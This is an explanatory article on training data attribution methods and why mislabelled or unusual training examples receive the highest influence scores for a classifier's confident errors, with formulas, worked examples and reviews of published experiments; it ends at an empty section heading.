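# Mislabelled and atypical training examples as apparent sources of a model's confident test errors

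## What does it mean to blame a training example for a wrong prediction?

Training data attribution traces a machine-learning model's prediction back to the examples the model learned from. Developers mostly use it when a model gives a badly wrong answer on a new input and they want to know which parts of the training data are responsible. Statisticians built the underlying tools in the 1970s and 1980s, largely for small regression problems, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to modern classifiers in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) observed in *RelatIF* that the training examples with the highest influence scores are often mislabelled or outliers, and that the same few keep turning up for quite different predictions.

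Imagine a classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, trained on 10,000 photographs of animals. Every photograph has a label, the class that someone recorded for it. The classifier now receives a new photograph of a sheep on a hillside and gives "dog" a probability of 0.96 and "sheep" a probability of 0.03. An attribution method scores all 10,000 training photographs against this one prediction and returns the five it ranks as most responsible:

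1. a sheep that someone filed under "dog"
2. a dalmatian, labelled "dog"
3. a sheepdog standing among sheep, labelled "dog"
4. a poodle in a woollen coat, seen from behind, labelled "dog"
5. a badly overexposed dog, labelled "dog", which the trained model classifies as a cat

The list is invented, but it resembles a real case. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) examined a network that classified a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training images were a dalmatian and a picture containing both a dog and a sheep. Whether the sheep labelled "dog" in the invented list is to blame, as it appears to be, depends on what the score measures.

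### Taking an example away

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. For a classifier, the loss on an example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's label. The sheep photograph has a loss of −ln 0.03, about 3.5, on its true label. If the true label were "dog", the loss would be about 0.04. A confident error is a test input like the sheep photograph, for which the model gives high probability to a wrong class, so the loss on the true label is large.

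The plainest way to give "responsible" a meaning is to take a training example away. Train the model on everything, train it again without the example, and compare the two losses on the test input. The difference is the leave-one-out effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, define it as follows, in slightly different notation:

LOO(z, t) = L(t, θ′) − L(t, θ)

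Here z is the training example, t is the test input together with a label, θ is the parameters after training on the full set, and θ′ is the parameters after training without z. A positive result means the loss on t is higher without z, so training on z helped the model on t. A negative result means the model does better on t without z.

The definition is clear, but applying it to a training set of n examples takes n + 1 rounds of training, one on the full set and one without each example. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* does this with 222 retrainings for a model that predicts the sex of penguins from body measurements, and calculates that 1,000 examples at a day per training run would take almost three years. Two runs on identical data can also give different predictions when the starting parameters or the order of the examples differ. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that separating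 the effect of one deletion from this variation takes many repeated runs. In practice, nearly everyone therefore estimates the effect of removing an example.

### The influence function

Koh and Liang's estimate rests on a small change of question. Suppose that z stays in the training set but its weight in the total loss goes up by a tiny amount. How fast does the loss on t respond? Deleting z amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so multiplying the rate of response by −1/n gives a prediction of the leave-one-out effect, with no retraining. The rate has a closed form, the influence function:

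I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The rightmost term, ∇L(z), is the training gradient. A gradient has one entry per parameter and gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly raise the loss on an example. Training steps go in the opposite direction. An example that the model already fits well has a gradient close to zero and barely changes the parameters, while a high-loss example changes them much more. This is one reason why so many examples at the top of the lists have high loss.

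H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move in each direction. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training examples. In directions where the loss curves steeply, a small move would worsen the fit to many of those examples, so z can shift the parameters less than in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The product −H⁻¹∇L(z) is the predicted shift in the parameters per unit of extra weight on z.

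The test gradient, ∇L(t), converts that shift into a change in the loss on the test input. The score is positive if the shift is in a direction that raises that loss.

Suppose a toy model has two parameters, the test gradient for the sheep photograph is (1, 1), and the training gradient for the sheep labelled "dog" is (−1, −1). The gradients point in opposite directions, so improving the fit to the wrong label raises the loss on the test photograph. If the curvature is 2 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second, the inverse Hessian multiplies the two entries by 0.5 and 2. The score is then 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and four fifths of it comes from the second parameter, which the rest of the data constrains only weakly. Deleting the mislabelled image is predicted to lower the test loss by 2.5/10,000, or 0.00025, from 3.5, so an example can rank high on a list of influential examples and still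 account for very little of the error.

The derivation assumes that the training loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and that the model has reached the bottom of the bowl. Deep networks generally satisfy neither condition, and other methods avoid parts of the calculation. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which drops the Hessian and instead sums the products of the training and test gradients, each multiplied by the step size, over several checkpoints saved during training. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced representer points, which use only the last layer of the network and split the score of a class into one contribution per training example. A contribution is large when the example resembles the test input and carries a large weight.

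### Harmful to which label?

The sign convention for influence scores varies between papers. In Koh and Liang's formula, a positive score marks an example that raises the test loss, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the same convention. Barshan and colleagues reverse the sign, and TracIn scores are also positive for examples that reduce the loss. Here and below, we therefore call an example harmful if it raises the loss on the true label of the test input, and helpful if it lowers that loss.

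Whether a training example counts as harmful depends on which label is used for the test input, and the formulas don't require the true one. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that it can be any label. For the sheep photograph, one can ask which training images raised the loss on "sheep" or which ones lowered the loss on "dog". The dalmatian is harmful by the first measure but supports the prediction by the second, so a person who saw both lists without their headings might think that the methods gave conflicting results.

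With only two classes, the lists are exact reverses of each other, since whatever raises one probability lowers the other. When the model is confident, the scores for the predicted label are also much smaller than those for the other label, by a factor of about 32 at probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03. With more classes, the reversal is only approximate. For example, a training image that shifts probability from "sheep" and "dog" to "goat" raises the loss on both "sheep" and "dog".

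Published examples use both versions. Barshan and colleagues explained why their network classified a red truck as a car by listing the training images that most supported "car", and found red cars of similar shape and shade. In a list for the true label, "truck", those cars would probably be among the harmful examples. Representer points complicate this further because they explain a class score, not a loss. Yeh and colleagues call training examples excitatory if they raise that score and inhibitory if they lower it. Garima and colleagues caution that excitatory examples match the loss-reducing ones only when the model classified the test input correctly, and match the loss-increasing ones when it did not.

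Harmful training examples are often labelled with the wrongly predicted class, as Bacha and George found, but some have the same label as the test example. When Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, many of the training images that were harmful for a test 7 were also 7s. They differed so much from the test image in the features the model used that training on them lowered the probability it assigned to the test image being a 7.

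### Wrong, odd, or merely misclassified

A ranking mixes mislabelled examples, such as the sheep filed under "dog", with atypical ones. The poodle in the woollen coat is labelled correctly but is atypical because the picture is unlike most pictures of dogs. The sheepdog among sheep is atypical because it is ambiguous, and a second label would fit it too. Koh and Liang found an ambiguous image in a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. It contained both animals, and the model's confidence in it was 77%, while the next lowest in the set was 90%.

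Ambiguous and mislabelled examples are not always easy to tell apart. Yeh and colleagues tested an animal classifier on 181 photographs of antelopes. It got 15 wrong, 12 of them by predicting "deer", and for all 12 the same four training images were among the most inhibitory. Each of the four shows antelopes but is labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues call this noise in the labels, but the labels are incomplete rather than false, so the images are better described as atypical. Their suggested remedies, allowing several labels per image or dropping the confusing images, fit that description, since neither replaces a wrong label with a right one. None of the four images is labelled "deer", so they help explain why the model did not answer "antelope" but explain much less about why it answered "deer".

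The overexposed dog is correctly labelled, but the model gets it wrong. Barshan and colleagues give a similar example from a model that guesses the language of a surname. For the Russian name Vasyukov, the influence function picked out six training names, among them Tokovoi, Bakai and Jugai. All six are Russian names labelled "Russian", but the model classifies them as Japanese. Someone who glanced at the word "Japanese" beside each name could easily think they were mislabelled.

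"Misclassified" describes the model's answer and "mislabelled" describes the record, and either can occur without the other. A flexible network may learn a wrong label so thoroughly that it predicts that label. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) points out that the loss on such an example is then small, and that its gradient and self-influence (the estimated effect of an example on the model's loss on that same example) shrink too. A mislabelled example can therefore rank far down a list, below correctly labelled ones. The dalmatian is correctly labelled and not an especially odd dog, but it happens to resemble a sheep.

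### Three claims that a list may carry

A developer who presents such a list as an explanation may mean that the labels are wrong, that the examples affect the model in general, or that they cause this particular error. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Whether a label is wrong does not depend on the model, and a person can usually tell by looking at the photograph. A high harmful score alone does not show that the label is wrong. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, trained a network on a standard set of handwritten digits, with its labels untouched, and examined a 4 that the network classified as a 2. The harmful training images they list were 2s that looked like the misclassified digit. They then trained another network to tell 4s from 9s after deliberately relabelling a fifth of the 9s as 4s. All ten of the most harmful images for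 one misclassified digit had false labels. On chest X-rays with similar tampering, three of the ten most harmful images had false labels, and the harmful images also included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. The same basic formula produced all three lists.

A training example affects the model in general when it shifts the parameters a good deal, and with them the predictions on many inputs. Barshan and colleagues call this global influence, and call an example's effect on one prediction local influence. They show a single high-loss training digit that ranks first for several different test images. An example can be unusual without having this effect. *Influential Instances* distinguishes outliers, which lie far from the other data, from influential examples, whose removal changes the model.

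The claim that an example causes this error is the most demanding of the three. It means that the model would have classified the test input correctly if the example had been absent or correctly labelled. It also assumes that the test label is right. An example can be harmful without causing the error. Removing the sheep filed under "dog" might raise the probability of "sheep" from 0.03 to 0.05, which is a real effect but doesn't change the answer. In the penguin data, removing the most influential example moved the predicted probability by 1.2 percentage points on average. The length of a list of influential examples is also uninformative, because a request for the top ten returns ten even if, as *Influential Instances* warns, only three had a real effect.

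Training data can also cause an error when every label is correct. Koh and Liang demonstrated this by training a model on the records of diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital. The 20,000 patients included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example, three of them harmful and one helpful. The scores identified the relevant part of the data, but these four records were accurate. The deliberate fault was the removal of the other 20 children, who cannot appear in any list of influential examples because a method can only score examples that are in the training set.

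Judging examples one at a time creates the opposite problem. Garima and colleagues observe that when a training set contains copies or near copies of an example, deleting one is likely to change nothing, even though the copies together matter a great deal. If forty sheep in the imagined collection had gone into the "dog" folder, removing the one at the top of the list would leave thirty-nine, and the model might well still label the hillside sheep a dog. The forty could still be the cause of the error, but testing this would require removing or relabelling them together.

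## Why do mislabelled and unusual examples get the highest scores?

An influence score is a product of several factors, one of which measures only how badly the model fits the training example. A wrong label usually makes that factor large, whatever the test input is. The factors are easiest to see in logistic regression, for which Koh and Liang write out the full score.

### The score in logistic regression

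Logistic regression multiplies each number in the input by a parameter, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. With two labels, written as 1 and −1, the probability of label y for an input x is

p(y | x) = σ(y θᵀx), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Its gradient for a training example z, with input x and label y, is

∇L(z) = −r · y · x, where r = 1 − p(y | x)

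The number r is the residual, which here is the probability that the model gives to the label opposite the recorded one. Putting the training gradient and the test gradient into the influence function gives

I(z, t) = −y_t y · r_t · r · (x_tᵀ H⁻¹ x)

where the subscript t marks the test input. The factor −y_t y is +1 if the two labels differ and −1 if they match, and r_t and r are the residuals of the test input and the training example. The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are, with directions of low curvature counting for more. If the labels differ and the inputs are similar, the score is positive and the training example is harmful.

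The residual is close to 0 for a training example that the model fits well and close to 1 for one that it gets badly wrong. Since r = 1 − e^(−loss), a loss of 0.02 gives a residual of about 0.02, a loss of 3 gives 0.95, and a loss of 10 gives almost exactly 1. Increasing the loss beyond about 3 therefore adds hardly anything to the score. The score differs much more between badly fitted and well-fitted examples. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9999, the residual is 0.0001, and a mislabelled example with a residual of 0.95 has 9,500 times as much weight.

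Suppose the imagined classifier only has to tell dogs from sheep, and it has classified the hillside sheep as a dog. Two training photographs labelled "dog" could be the source of the error. One shows a white dog on a similar hillside, and the model fits it well. The other shows a newborn lamb in a dark barn, mislabelled as a dog, which the model still classifies as a sheep.

| Training photograph | Similarity to the test photograph | Residual | Product |
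|---|---|---|---|
| White dog, labelled "dog" | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Newborn lamb, labelled "dog" | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The lamb scores about five times as high as the dog, although the dog is nine times as similar to the test photograph. The dog would need a similarity of 4.75 to match the lamb's score. If similarity cannot exceed 1, no example with a residual of 0.02 can outrank the lamb. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey describes the same imbalance for gradients in general. Gradient sizes can differ by several orders of magnitude across a training set, so an example that is relevant to a prediction may need a gradient orders of magnitude better aligned with the test gradient to score as high as one with a large gradient.

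A ranking of single examples also does not show how many there are of each kind. If the training set contains 100 white dogs like this one, their scores add up to 1.8, 19 times the lamb's score, but the lamb still ranks first. Such sums are only a rough guide, and the survey reports that they tend to underestimate the effect of removing a related group.

### Unusual examples with correct labels

An example can have a large residual without being mislabelled. Koh and Liang's ambiguous photograph of a dog and a fish had a residual of 0.23, more than twice the next largest. They made imperceptible changes to this one photograph, retrained the top layer of the network, and flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test photographs of a dog. They explain that ambiguous and mislabelled images are good targets for such manipulation because their high loss makes them influential. The experiment shows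 that one poorly fitted example can change many predictions, though removing the photograph might have had a much smaller effect.

The inverse Hessian gives unusual inputs a second advantage. In logistic regression the Hessian is

H = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the label of training example i. Each example adds curvature in the direction of its own input. The amount depends on pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when pᵢ is 0.99. A direction that few examples occupy has little curvature, and inverting the matrix turns low curvature into high weight.

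Suppose every input has exactly one feature, coded as 1, and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the same for every example. A feature that occurs in one of 1,000 examples then has 1/500 of the curvature of a feature that occurs in half of them, so it has 500 times the weight in the inverse. This extra weight only affects the score if the test input also has the rare feature, whereas a large residual enlarges an example's scores for every test input.

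Koh and Liang's hospital model, whose training data included four children, is a realistic example. When the model made an error on another child, the rare "child" feature contributed a good deal to the size of those four children's scores. Reading the model's parameters would not have revealed this, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the "child" feature.

Koh and Liang left out one factor of the score at a time for their model of handwritten 1s and 7s. Without the training residual, many images that should have scored close to zero got high scores. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful for a test 7 and every training 1 appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. The inverse Hessian can make the similarity negative, so one 7 can be harmful to another.

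That comparison used the full formula as its standard. But Koh and Liang also removed examples and retrained a logistic regression for all ten digits, and the changes in loss closely matched the predictions. At least in a model this simple, the extra weight for poorly fitted examples is mostly justified, because removing them does change the model more.

When the curvature is negative in some directions, as it can be in deep networks, Koh and Liang add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian. This damping also limits the weight of rare directions. With a constant of 0.01, a direction with curvature 0.0001 gets a weight of about 99 instead of 10,000.

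### Residual and leverage

Statisticians knew about both effects long before anyone applied influence functions to neural networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey traces the subject back to work on outliers in linear regression, where a single bad data point can shift the fitted line by any amount. Some early methods identified the outlier as the point with the largest residual, the gap between the observed and the fitted value. Cook and Weisberg later proved that, under other assumptions about how outliers arise, the point most likely to be an outlier may not have the largest residual.

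The second ingredient is leverage, which measures how far an input lies from the others and so how much it could affect the fit. Rodríguez's *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data* explains how Daryl Pregibon extended these tools to logistic regression in 1981. The Pearson residual is the difference between the observed and fitted values, divided by its estimated standard deviation. For a single example with two possible labels, its size is √(r/(1 − r)). Rodríguez suggests looking more closely at values above 2, which occur when the model gives the recorded label a probability below 0.2. The value is about 4.4 for the lamb and 0.14 for the white dog.

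Cook's distance combines residual and leverage into one measure of how far the parameters move when an example is removed. With P for the Pearson residual, h for the leverage and k for the number of parameters, Pregibon's approximation works out as

D = P² h / (k(1 − h)²)

The influence function gives nearly the same quantity when the test input is the training example itself. It predicts that deleting the example will raise its own loss by P²h. When leverage is small, this self-influence is about k times Cook's distance, a diagnostic that statisticians have used for decades.

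Self-influence depends on the square of the residual, because the same example serves as both the training example and the test input. For the same input, a residual of 0.95 gives a self-influence more than 2,000 times that of a residual of 0.02. Zhu and Cangelosi add that clean examples usually score low because the rest of the data supports them. In regression terms, they have low leverage as well as small residuals.

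### More than two classes

Most image classifiers have more than two classes and end in a softmax, a function that turns one output number per class into probabilities that add up to 1. If aⱼ is the output for class j, its probability is e^(aⱼ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. Differentiating the loss with respect to aⱼ gives

∂L/∂aⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

where yⱼ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for every other class. The residual is now a list of numbers, the probabilities minus the label.

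In the last layer of a network, the gradient for each class is its residual times the features, which are the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input. Without the Hessian, the product of a training gradient and a test gradient therefore has two factors. One is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two residual lists, and the other is the similarity of the two examples' features.

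Take three classes, dog, sheep and cat, and suppose the model gives the hillside sheep probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. Its residuals for the true label are 0.96, −0.97 and 0.01. Three training images from the original list, all labelled "dog", might compare as follows:

| Training image | Probabilities (dog, sheep, cat) | Residuals | Product with the test residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep filed under "dog" | 0.05, 0.94, 0.01 | −0.95, 0.94, 0.01 | −1.82 |
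| Overexposed dog | 0.05, 0.01, 0.94 | −0.95, 0.01, 0.94 | −0.91 |
| Dalmatian | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.03 |

A negative product means that the gradients oppose each other if the features are similar, so all three images are harmful. The sheep labelled "dog" has the largest product because its residuals involve the same two classes as the test error, in the opposite direction. The overexposed dog is correctly labelled and has nothing to do with sheep, but its product is still half as large because training on it raises the probability of "dog". The dalmatian would need to be about 30 times as similar to the test image as the overexposed dog is to be equally harmful.

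With many classes, a large residual is no longer enough for a high score. A frog labelled "truck" may have a very large loss, but if its residuals for "dog" and "sheep" are close to zero, its last-layer product with this test error is also close to zero. The Hessian makes the separation between classes less clean because it can link their parameters.

### What confidence adds

The test residual r_t is 0.97 when a two-class model gives the true label a probability of 0.03, and 0.55 when it gives 0.45. Because r_t multiplies every training example's score by the same number, a confident error has larger scores than a marginal one, but its confidence doesn't move mislabelled examples up the list. Doubling every number in the test input would make the wrong prediction more confident and double every similarity without changing the order.

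The size of the scores can still matter to a developer who inspects every training example above a fixed cutoff. Other things being equal, a confident error will produce a longer list than a marginal one, even if no training example is more relevant to the confident error.

With more than two classes, confidence can also change the order of the examples' scores. Suppose the model had been less sure about the hillside sheep, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30 for dog, sheep and cat. The test residuals would be 0.45, −0.75 and 0.30. The product would then be −1.13 for the sheep filed under "dog" and −0.15 for the overexposed dog, so the second would be about an eighth the size of the first instead of half. Training on the overexposed dog lowers the probability of "cat", which now reduces the test error and offsets part of the harm. When the model is confident in its error, almost all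 of the residual is on two classes, so any poorly fitted image labelled "dog" can score highly.

### Lower loss, smaller gradient

The link between loss and score extends well beyond logistic regression. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, prove it for losses that depend on a single output number a. The loss must be twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning that it always curves upwards. It must also either decrease steadily as a increases or be symmetric about zero. Then

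ℓ(a) < ℓ(a′) implies |ℓ′(a)| < |ℓ′(a′)|

so the example with the lower loss always has the smaller gradient at the output.

If the loss decreases steadily, a lower loss means a larger output. Because the curve bends upwards, its negative slope gets closer to zero as the output grows, so the gradient shrinks. The same argument works on either side of zero for a symmetric loss. The logistic loss and the squared error both meet these conditions.

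With several classes, the rule generally holds, but Hammoudeh and Lowd note exceptions. For example, suppose the model gives one training image a probability of 0.35 for its recorded label and 0.65 for one other class, and gives a second image 0.30 for its label and 0.35 for each of two other classes. The first image has the lower loss (1.05 against 1.20), but its residual list has the greater length (0.92 against 0.86).

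The theorem also covers only the gradient at the output. The gradient for each parameter is the output gradient multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that parameter. In logistic regression this rate is the input, so a bright image can have a larger gradient than a dim one with a somewhat higher loss.

The factor also appears in TracIn at every checkpoint, because each term in TracIn's sum contains a training gradient. Garima and colleagues found that misclassified training examples scored as strongly helpful or harmful for many different test inputs. They left these examples out of the lists they published for a text classifier and a large image classifier, so the lists look more sensible than the raw output would. This filter removes only examples whose recorded label differs from the model's prediction, so it would keep a mislabelled example whose wrong label the model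 has learned to predict.

The test residual plays a different role in TracIn because it changes from one checkpoint to the next. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that their theorem also applies to test inputs, so checkpoints with low test loss contribute little to the score. Late checkpoints, where the model is already confident of "dog", have small test gradients if a developer asks what supported "dog", and large ones if the developer asks about the true label, "sheep". Confidence can therefore affect the order of a TracIn list even with only two classes.

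Representer points contain the factor in plain sight. For class j, the contribution of a training example is

−(1/(2λn)) · (pⱼ − yⱼ) · (f · f_t)

where f and f_t are the features of the training example and the test input, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights in the last layer. Yeh and colleagues point out that both the weight and the feature similarity must be large for a large contribution. There is no test residual, because the method explains a class score. If the network has already been through training, Yeh and colleagues refit its last layer to reproduce the original outputs. The probabilities of the original model then take the place of the recorded label in the formula, so a wrong label matters only through what the network learned from it.

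In *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) argue that a factor of this kind is hard to avoid. They list five requirements for a score and prove that any score that meets all five must be a measure of similarity multiplied by a weight for the training example that is the same for every test input. Influence functions and representer points have this form, with the residual as the weight. TracIn extends it by using a separate weight and similarity for each checkpoint.

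One of the five requirements is that a training example with no effect on its own prediction must have no effect on any other. This seems reasonable for an isolated photograph, but less so for one of many near copies, which may affect predictions only as a group. The theorem also leaves the choice of weight open, so a method can meet the requirements without using the residual.

Hammoudeh and Lowd call the dependence on loss a low-loss penalty because it lowers the score of every example that the model fits confidently. They accept that large gradients have large effects on training, but argue that the estimates rely on them too heavily and so overlook groups of examples that fit well because they support one another. Their argument is compatible with Koh and Liang's retraining results, which concern single examples. To reduce the reliance on large gradients, both RelatIF and Hammoudeh and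 Lowd's own method divide the estimates by some measure of the gradient's size.

### Wrong labels that the network has already learned

So far, the mislabelled example has had a large residual because the model still gives its label a low probability. The residual shrinks once the network learns the label. Suppose that by the end of training the lamb's residual has fallen from 0.95 to 0.002 and the white dog's from 0.02 to 0.001. With the same similarities, the lamb's product is now 0.0002 and the dog's is 0.0009, so the dog ranks first. Adding the products from the earlier and final checkpoints gives 0.0952 for the lamb and 0.0189 for the dog, so the lamb ranks first again.

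The lamb can still matter even though its final gradient is small. If the network predicts "dog" for it only because of its label, retraining without the lamb may well change the prediction back to "sheep". Researchers call this kind of effect memorisation, and methods that use only the final parameters, such as influence functions and representer points, can miss it.

Garima and colleagues compared the three approaches on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They changed the labels of 10% of the images to the wrong class that an earlier model had rated most likely, then trained a network to 99.6% accuracy on the altered labels. That accuracy leaves at most 200 errors, so the network had learned at least 4,800 of the 5,000 wrong labels. Ranking the images by self-influence over several checkpoints put more than 80% of the mislabelled ones in the first fifth of the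 list, where a random order would have put 20%. Influence functions and representer point weights, both computed from the final network, put fewer than half of them there.

The highest-ranked images also varied by checkpoint, with more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th and more mislabelled trucks at the 150th. Garima and colleagues think this is because the network learns different classes at different times. They advise choosing checkpoints at which the loss is falling steadily, since gradients after convergence are tiny and add little.

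Vanishing gradients can't fully explain TracIn's lead. Garima and colleagues ran the same comparison on handwritten digits with 10% wrong labels, and the network's accuracy on the altered training set was only 89.94%. It had apparently learned few of the wrong labels, so most of the mislabelled digits should still have had large residuals at the end of training. Yet TracIn found more of them than the other two methods. Errors in estimating the inverse Hessian, or the refitting that representer points require, may account for part of the difference.

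The advantage of checkpoints can also be small. *f-INE* (2025) introduces a method that allows for random variation between training runs, and tests it on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels changed at random. The method was almost exactly as good as TracIn at finding the changed labels, and only 3.83% ahead of influence functions on average.

The gradient that remains on a wrong label also depends on the network's design. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) measured the gradient of every training example after training, with 1% or 5% of the labels wrong. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using the average and spread of each batch of examples, mislabelled examples had clearly larger gradients than clean ones. Without it, their gradients were smaller and harder to tell apart from those of clean examples.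 The measurements don't separate the residual from the output's sensitivity to the parameters, so batch normalisation may have increased either one. In both cases, the same wrong label could rank near the top of the list in one network and much lower in another.

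## Does a high score mean that the label is wrong?

Researchers usually test this by changing the labels of a known share of the training examples, training a model on the altered data and ranking the examples by an attribution score. Since they know which labels they changed, they can count how many of them a person would find by checking the examples from the top of the list down.

The score is nearly always self-influence, the estimated effect of an example on the model's loss on that same example. Koh and Liang chose it because they assumed the person cleaning the data has no test set.

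### Finding planted errors

Koh and Liang ran the experiment on 4,147 emails from the Enron1 spam collection. They changed the labels of a random 10%, trained a logistic regression on the words in each email, and simulated a reviewer who corrects every changed label they check. They repeated this 40 times with different emails. Checking in order of self-influence found the changed labels and restored the model's test accuracy sooner than checking in order of training loss or at random.

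Garima and colleagues reported that checking the first fifth of their TracIn ranking on CIFAR-10 finds more than 80% of the wrong labels. This figure is the recall. A reviewer will also care about precision, the share of checked examples whose labels are wrong. The first fifth contains 10,000 images, including a little over 4,000 of the 5,000 planted errors, so the precision is just over 40% and the reviewer also looks at almost 6,000 correctly labelled images. At this depth, a perfect ranking would have reached a precision of 50% and a random one 10%. Influence functions and representer points stayed below 25%. Precision may well be higher near the top of the list, but even with a good ranking, a reviewer who has found most of the wrong labels will also have checked many correct ones.

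Newer methods have improved on these results only modestly. *f-INE* found planted errors about as well as TracIn on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. TRAK, which works with randomly compressed gradients, did worse than influence functions on the digits but better on CIFAR-10.

Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, object that an influence function assigns no influence to an example the model fits perfectly. Their method replaces the recorded labels with less informative ones, returns to the recorded labels in small steps, and adds up each example's effect along the way. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, keep the existing scores but weight each layer or other group of parameters separately. They learn the weights from 1,000 additional images, without information about which labels are wrong.

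Both papers changed 10% of the labels and reported the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. The AUC is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The last column of the table converts the AUC into the average number of correctly labelled images that rank above a mislabelled one.

| Study | Data and network | Method | AUC | Correct images ranked above a mislabelled one |
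|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 handwritten digits, small network | TracIn | 0.853 | about 132 of 900 |
| | | Integrated Influence | 0.885 | about 104 of 900 |
| | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-9 | TracIn | 0.677 | about 291 of 900 |
| | | Integrated Influence | 0.736 | about 238 of 900 |
| Li and colleagues | 50,000 ImageNet photographs, ResNet-18 | TracIn | 0.544 | about 20,500 of 45,000 |
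| | | TracIn with learned weights | 0.615 | about 17,300 of 45,000 |
| | 50,000 ImageNet photographs, ViT-B/16 | TracIn | 0.713 | about 12,900 of 45,000 |
| | | TracIn with learned weights | 0.836 | about 7,400 of 45,000 |

The data and the network affect the AUC more than the method does. Integrated Influence scores 0.03 higher than TracIn on the digits, but its AUC falls by 0.15 between the digits and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, TracIn is barely better than a random order. One possible reason is that ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a sample of this size has only about 50 images per class. Many correctly labelled photographs may then have as little support from the rest of the data as the mislabelled ones. Li and colleagues also ranked the images by a normalised version of self-influence, which may remove some of the differences in gradient size that make wrong labels stand out.

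### Is the loss enough?

A developer already has the loss on every training example, or can get it with one pass through the data. Self-influence takes more computation, and to justify that it should find errors that a ranking by loss would miss. In logistic regression, the size of the self-influence is the squared residual multiplied by a second factor, which is large for unusual inputs. The squared residual depends only on the loss, so only the second factor can make the two rankings differ.

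Suppose a mislabelled email contains a rare product name. The model can use that name to fit the wrong label, which reduces the residual to 0.5 and the loss to 0.69. A second email is correctly labelled and contains only common words, but it is a borderline case with a residual of 0.6 and a loss of 0.92, so it ranks first by loss. If the second factor, divided by the number of training examples, is 2 for the mislabelled email and 0.05 for the borderline one, deleting the mislabelled email is predicted to raise its own loss by 0.5, and deleting the borderline email is predicted to raise its own loss by 0.018. The mislabelled email therefore ranks first by self-influence.

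This may be why self-influence did better on the spam data, which contain many rare words. But the factor that moves the mislabelled email up the ranking would also move up a correctly labelled one. If the email with the product name had the right label and the model were just as unsure about it, its score would still be 0.5. Self-influence finds examples that the model can fit only by training on them, which often include rare, correctly labelled examples.

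Garima and colleagues did not compare TracIn with a ranking by loss, so their experiment does not show whether the average loss over the same checkpoints would have found the planted errors just as well.

Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, did include a ranking equivalent to the loss. It uses the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, which produces the same order. Their influence rankings used an example's effect on a separate reference set instead of its self-influence. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to sort web search snippets into eight subjects after changing some of the labels. For each ranking, they then removed the top 20% of examples and trained again. The table gives the retrained model's test accuracy, in percent, for three ways of choosing which labels to change.

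| Ranking used for removal | Random changes | One class to another | Dense clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 88.64 | 82.50 | 79.38 |
| Loss | 86.05 | 87.36 | 78.02 |
| Influence function | 83.24 | 81.71 | 79.51 |
| TracIn | 85.48 | 81.71 | 76.67 |
| Similarity to other examples | 89.43 | 85.00 | 81.53 |

The loss did better than both influence rankings in the first two columns and slightly worse than the influence function in the third. On a second dataset of film reviews, the loss and the influence function were within half a percentage point of each other in all three conditions. Together with the spam result, this suggests that influence scores do better than the loss in some settings but not in general, so it makes sense to try the loss first.

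Removing the top-ranked examples can also harm the model. With randomly changed labels, it did so for every ranking in the table except similarity. Dang and colleagues suggest that random wrong labels can act as a mild regulariser, stopping the network from fitting the training data too closely. Part of the drop in performance may have a simpler explanation. They changed at most 20% of the labels, so only a perfect ranking could have avoided discarding correctly labelled snippets, and those may have been the unusual ones that the model most needed.

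### Errors that support one another

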